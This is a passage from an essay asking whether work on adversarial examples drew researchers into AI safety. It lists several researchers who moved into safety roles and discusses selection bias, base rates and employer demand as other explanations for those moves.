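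- Aleksander Mądry, whose team made adversarial training the standard defence, became head of OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. The team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI moved him to other work the following year.
- Zico Kolter, a co-author of the 2019 paper on randomized smoothing, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee.
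- Hendrycks, who introduced the standard baseline for OOD detection, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.
- Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on provable defences, co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

At least two of these researchers were interested in safety early on. Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, before he published his defences against adversarial examples, and Hendrycks cited that agenda in his first paper on detection. Concern about safety may have led them to the research, instead of the other way round. Carlini, by contrast, still presented himself as an outsider to alignment in 2024, after co-writing a safety agenda in 2021.

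A list like this can't show that the subfield caused the moves, because it includes only people known to have made them. It leaves out everyone who worked on adversarial examples and then went into advertising, medical imaging or finance. Suppose 5,000 people have published on adversarial examples and 50 of them now work on safety. That 1% means little without the figure for similar researchers in other subfields. If 1% of them moved too, the subfield made no visible difference. If only 0.2% did, the subfield may have led about 40 extra people into safety, or it may have attracted people who already cared about safety.

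Demand from employers is another possible cause. Once language models became products, companies needed people who knew how to attack and defend them, and those people were mostly in robustness research. Some may have taken these jobs without changing their views on what matters. Their skills could still be useful for safety, as Anthropic's tests against adaptive attackers suggest, but that doesn't show that the subfield persuaded anyone to worry about advanced AI.

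Some people who already wanted to work on safety probably chose small image perturbations because the topic was respectable and easy to publish on. If Ray is right about those posters, these people might have done more good elsewhere, a loss that no list of successful moves can include. To estimate the net effect, someone would have to match everyone who published a robustness paper at a conference in, say, 2018 with researchers from other subfields who had similar records and similar interest in safety, and compare where both groups work now.
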